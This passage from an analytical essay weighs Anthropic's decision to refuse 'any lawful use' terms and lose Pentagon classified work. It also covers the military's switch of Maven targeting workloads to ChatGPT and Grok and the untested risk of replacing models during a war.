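Anthropic's case for staying is therefore much stronger if Grok took over the work than if ChatGPT did. The Pentagon uses several models and hasn't published which one does what. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster" than either. Those qualities are useful, but they don't show which model makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

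Changing suppliers also carried a risk. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cited a warning that operators would have to confirm that each replacement worked as the military expected. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", so the military replaced the models in its main targeting system during a war. The military may have tested them well, but it hasn't published the results.

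Anthropic accepted the "better us" argument only within limits. If it had cared only about keeping out a less careful supplier, it would have agreed to "any lawful use" and stayed. By refusing, it gave up whatever good it could have done by remaining the supplier.
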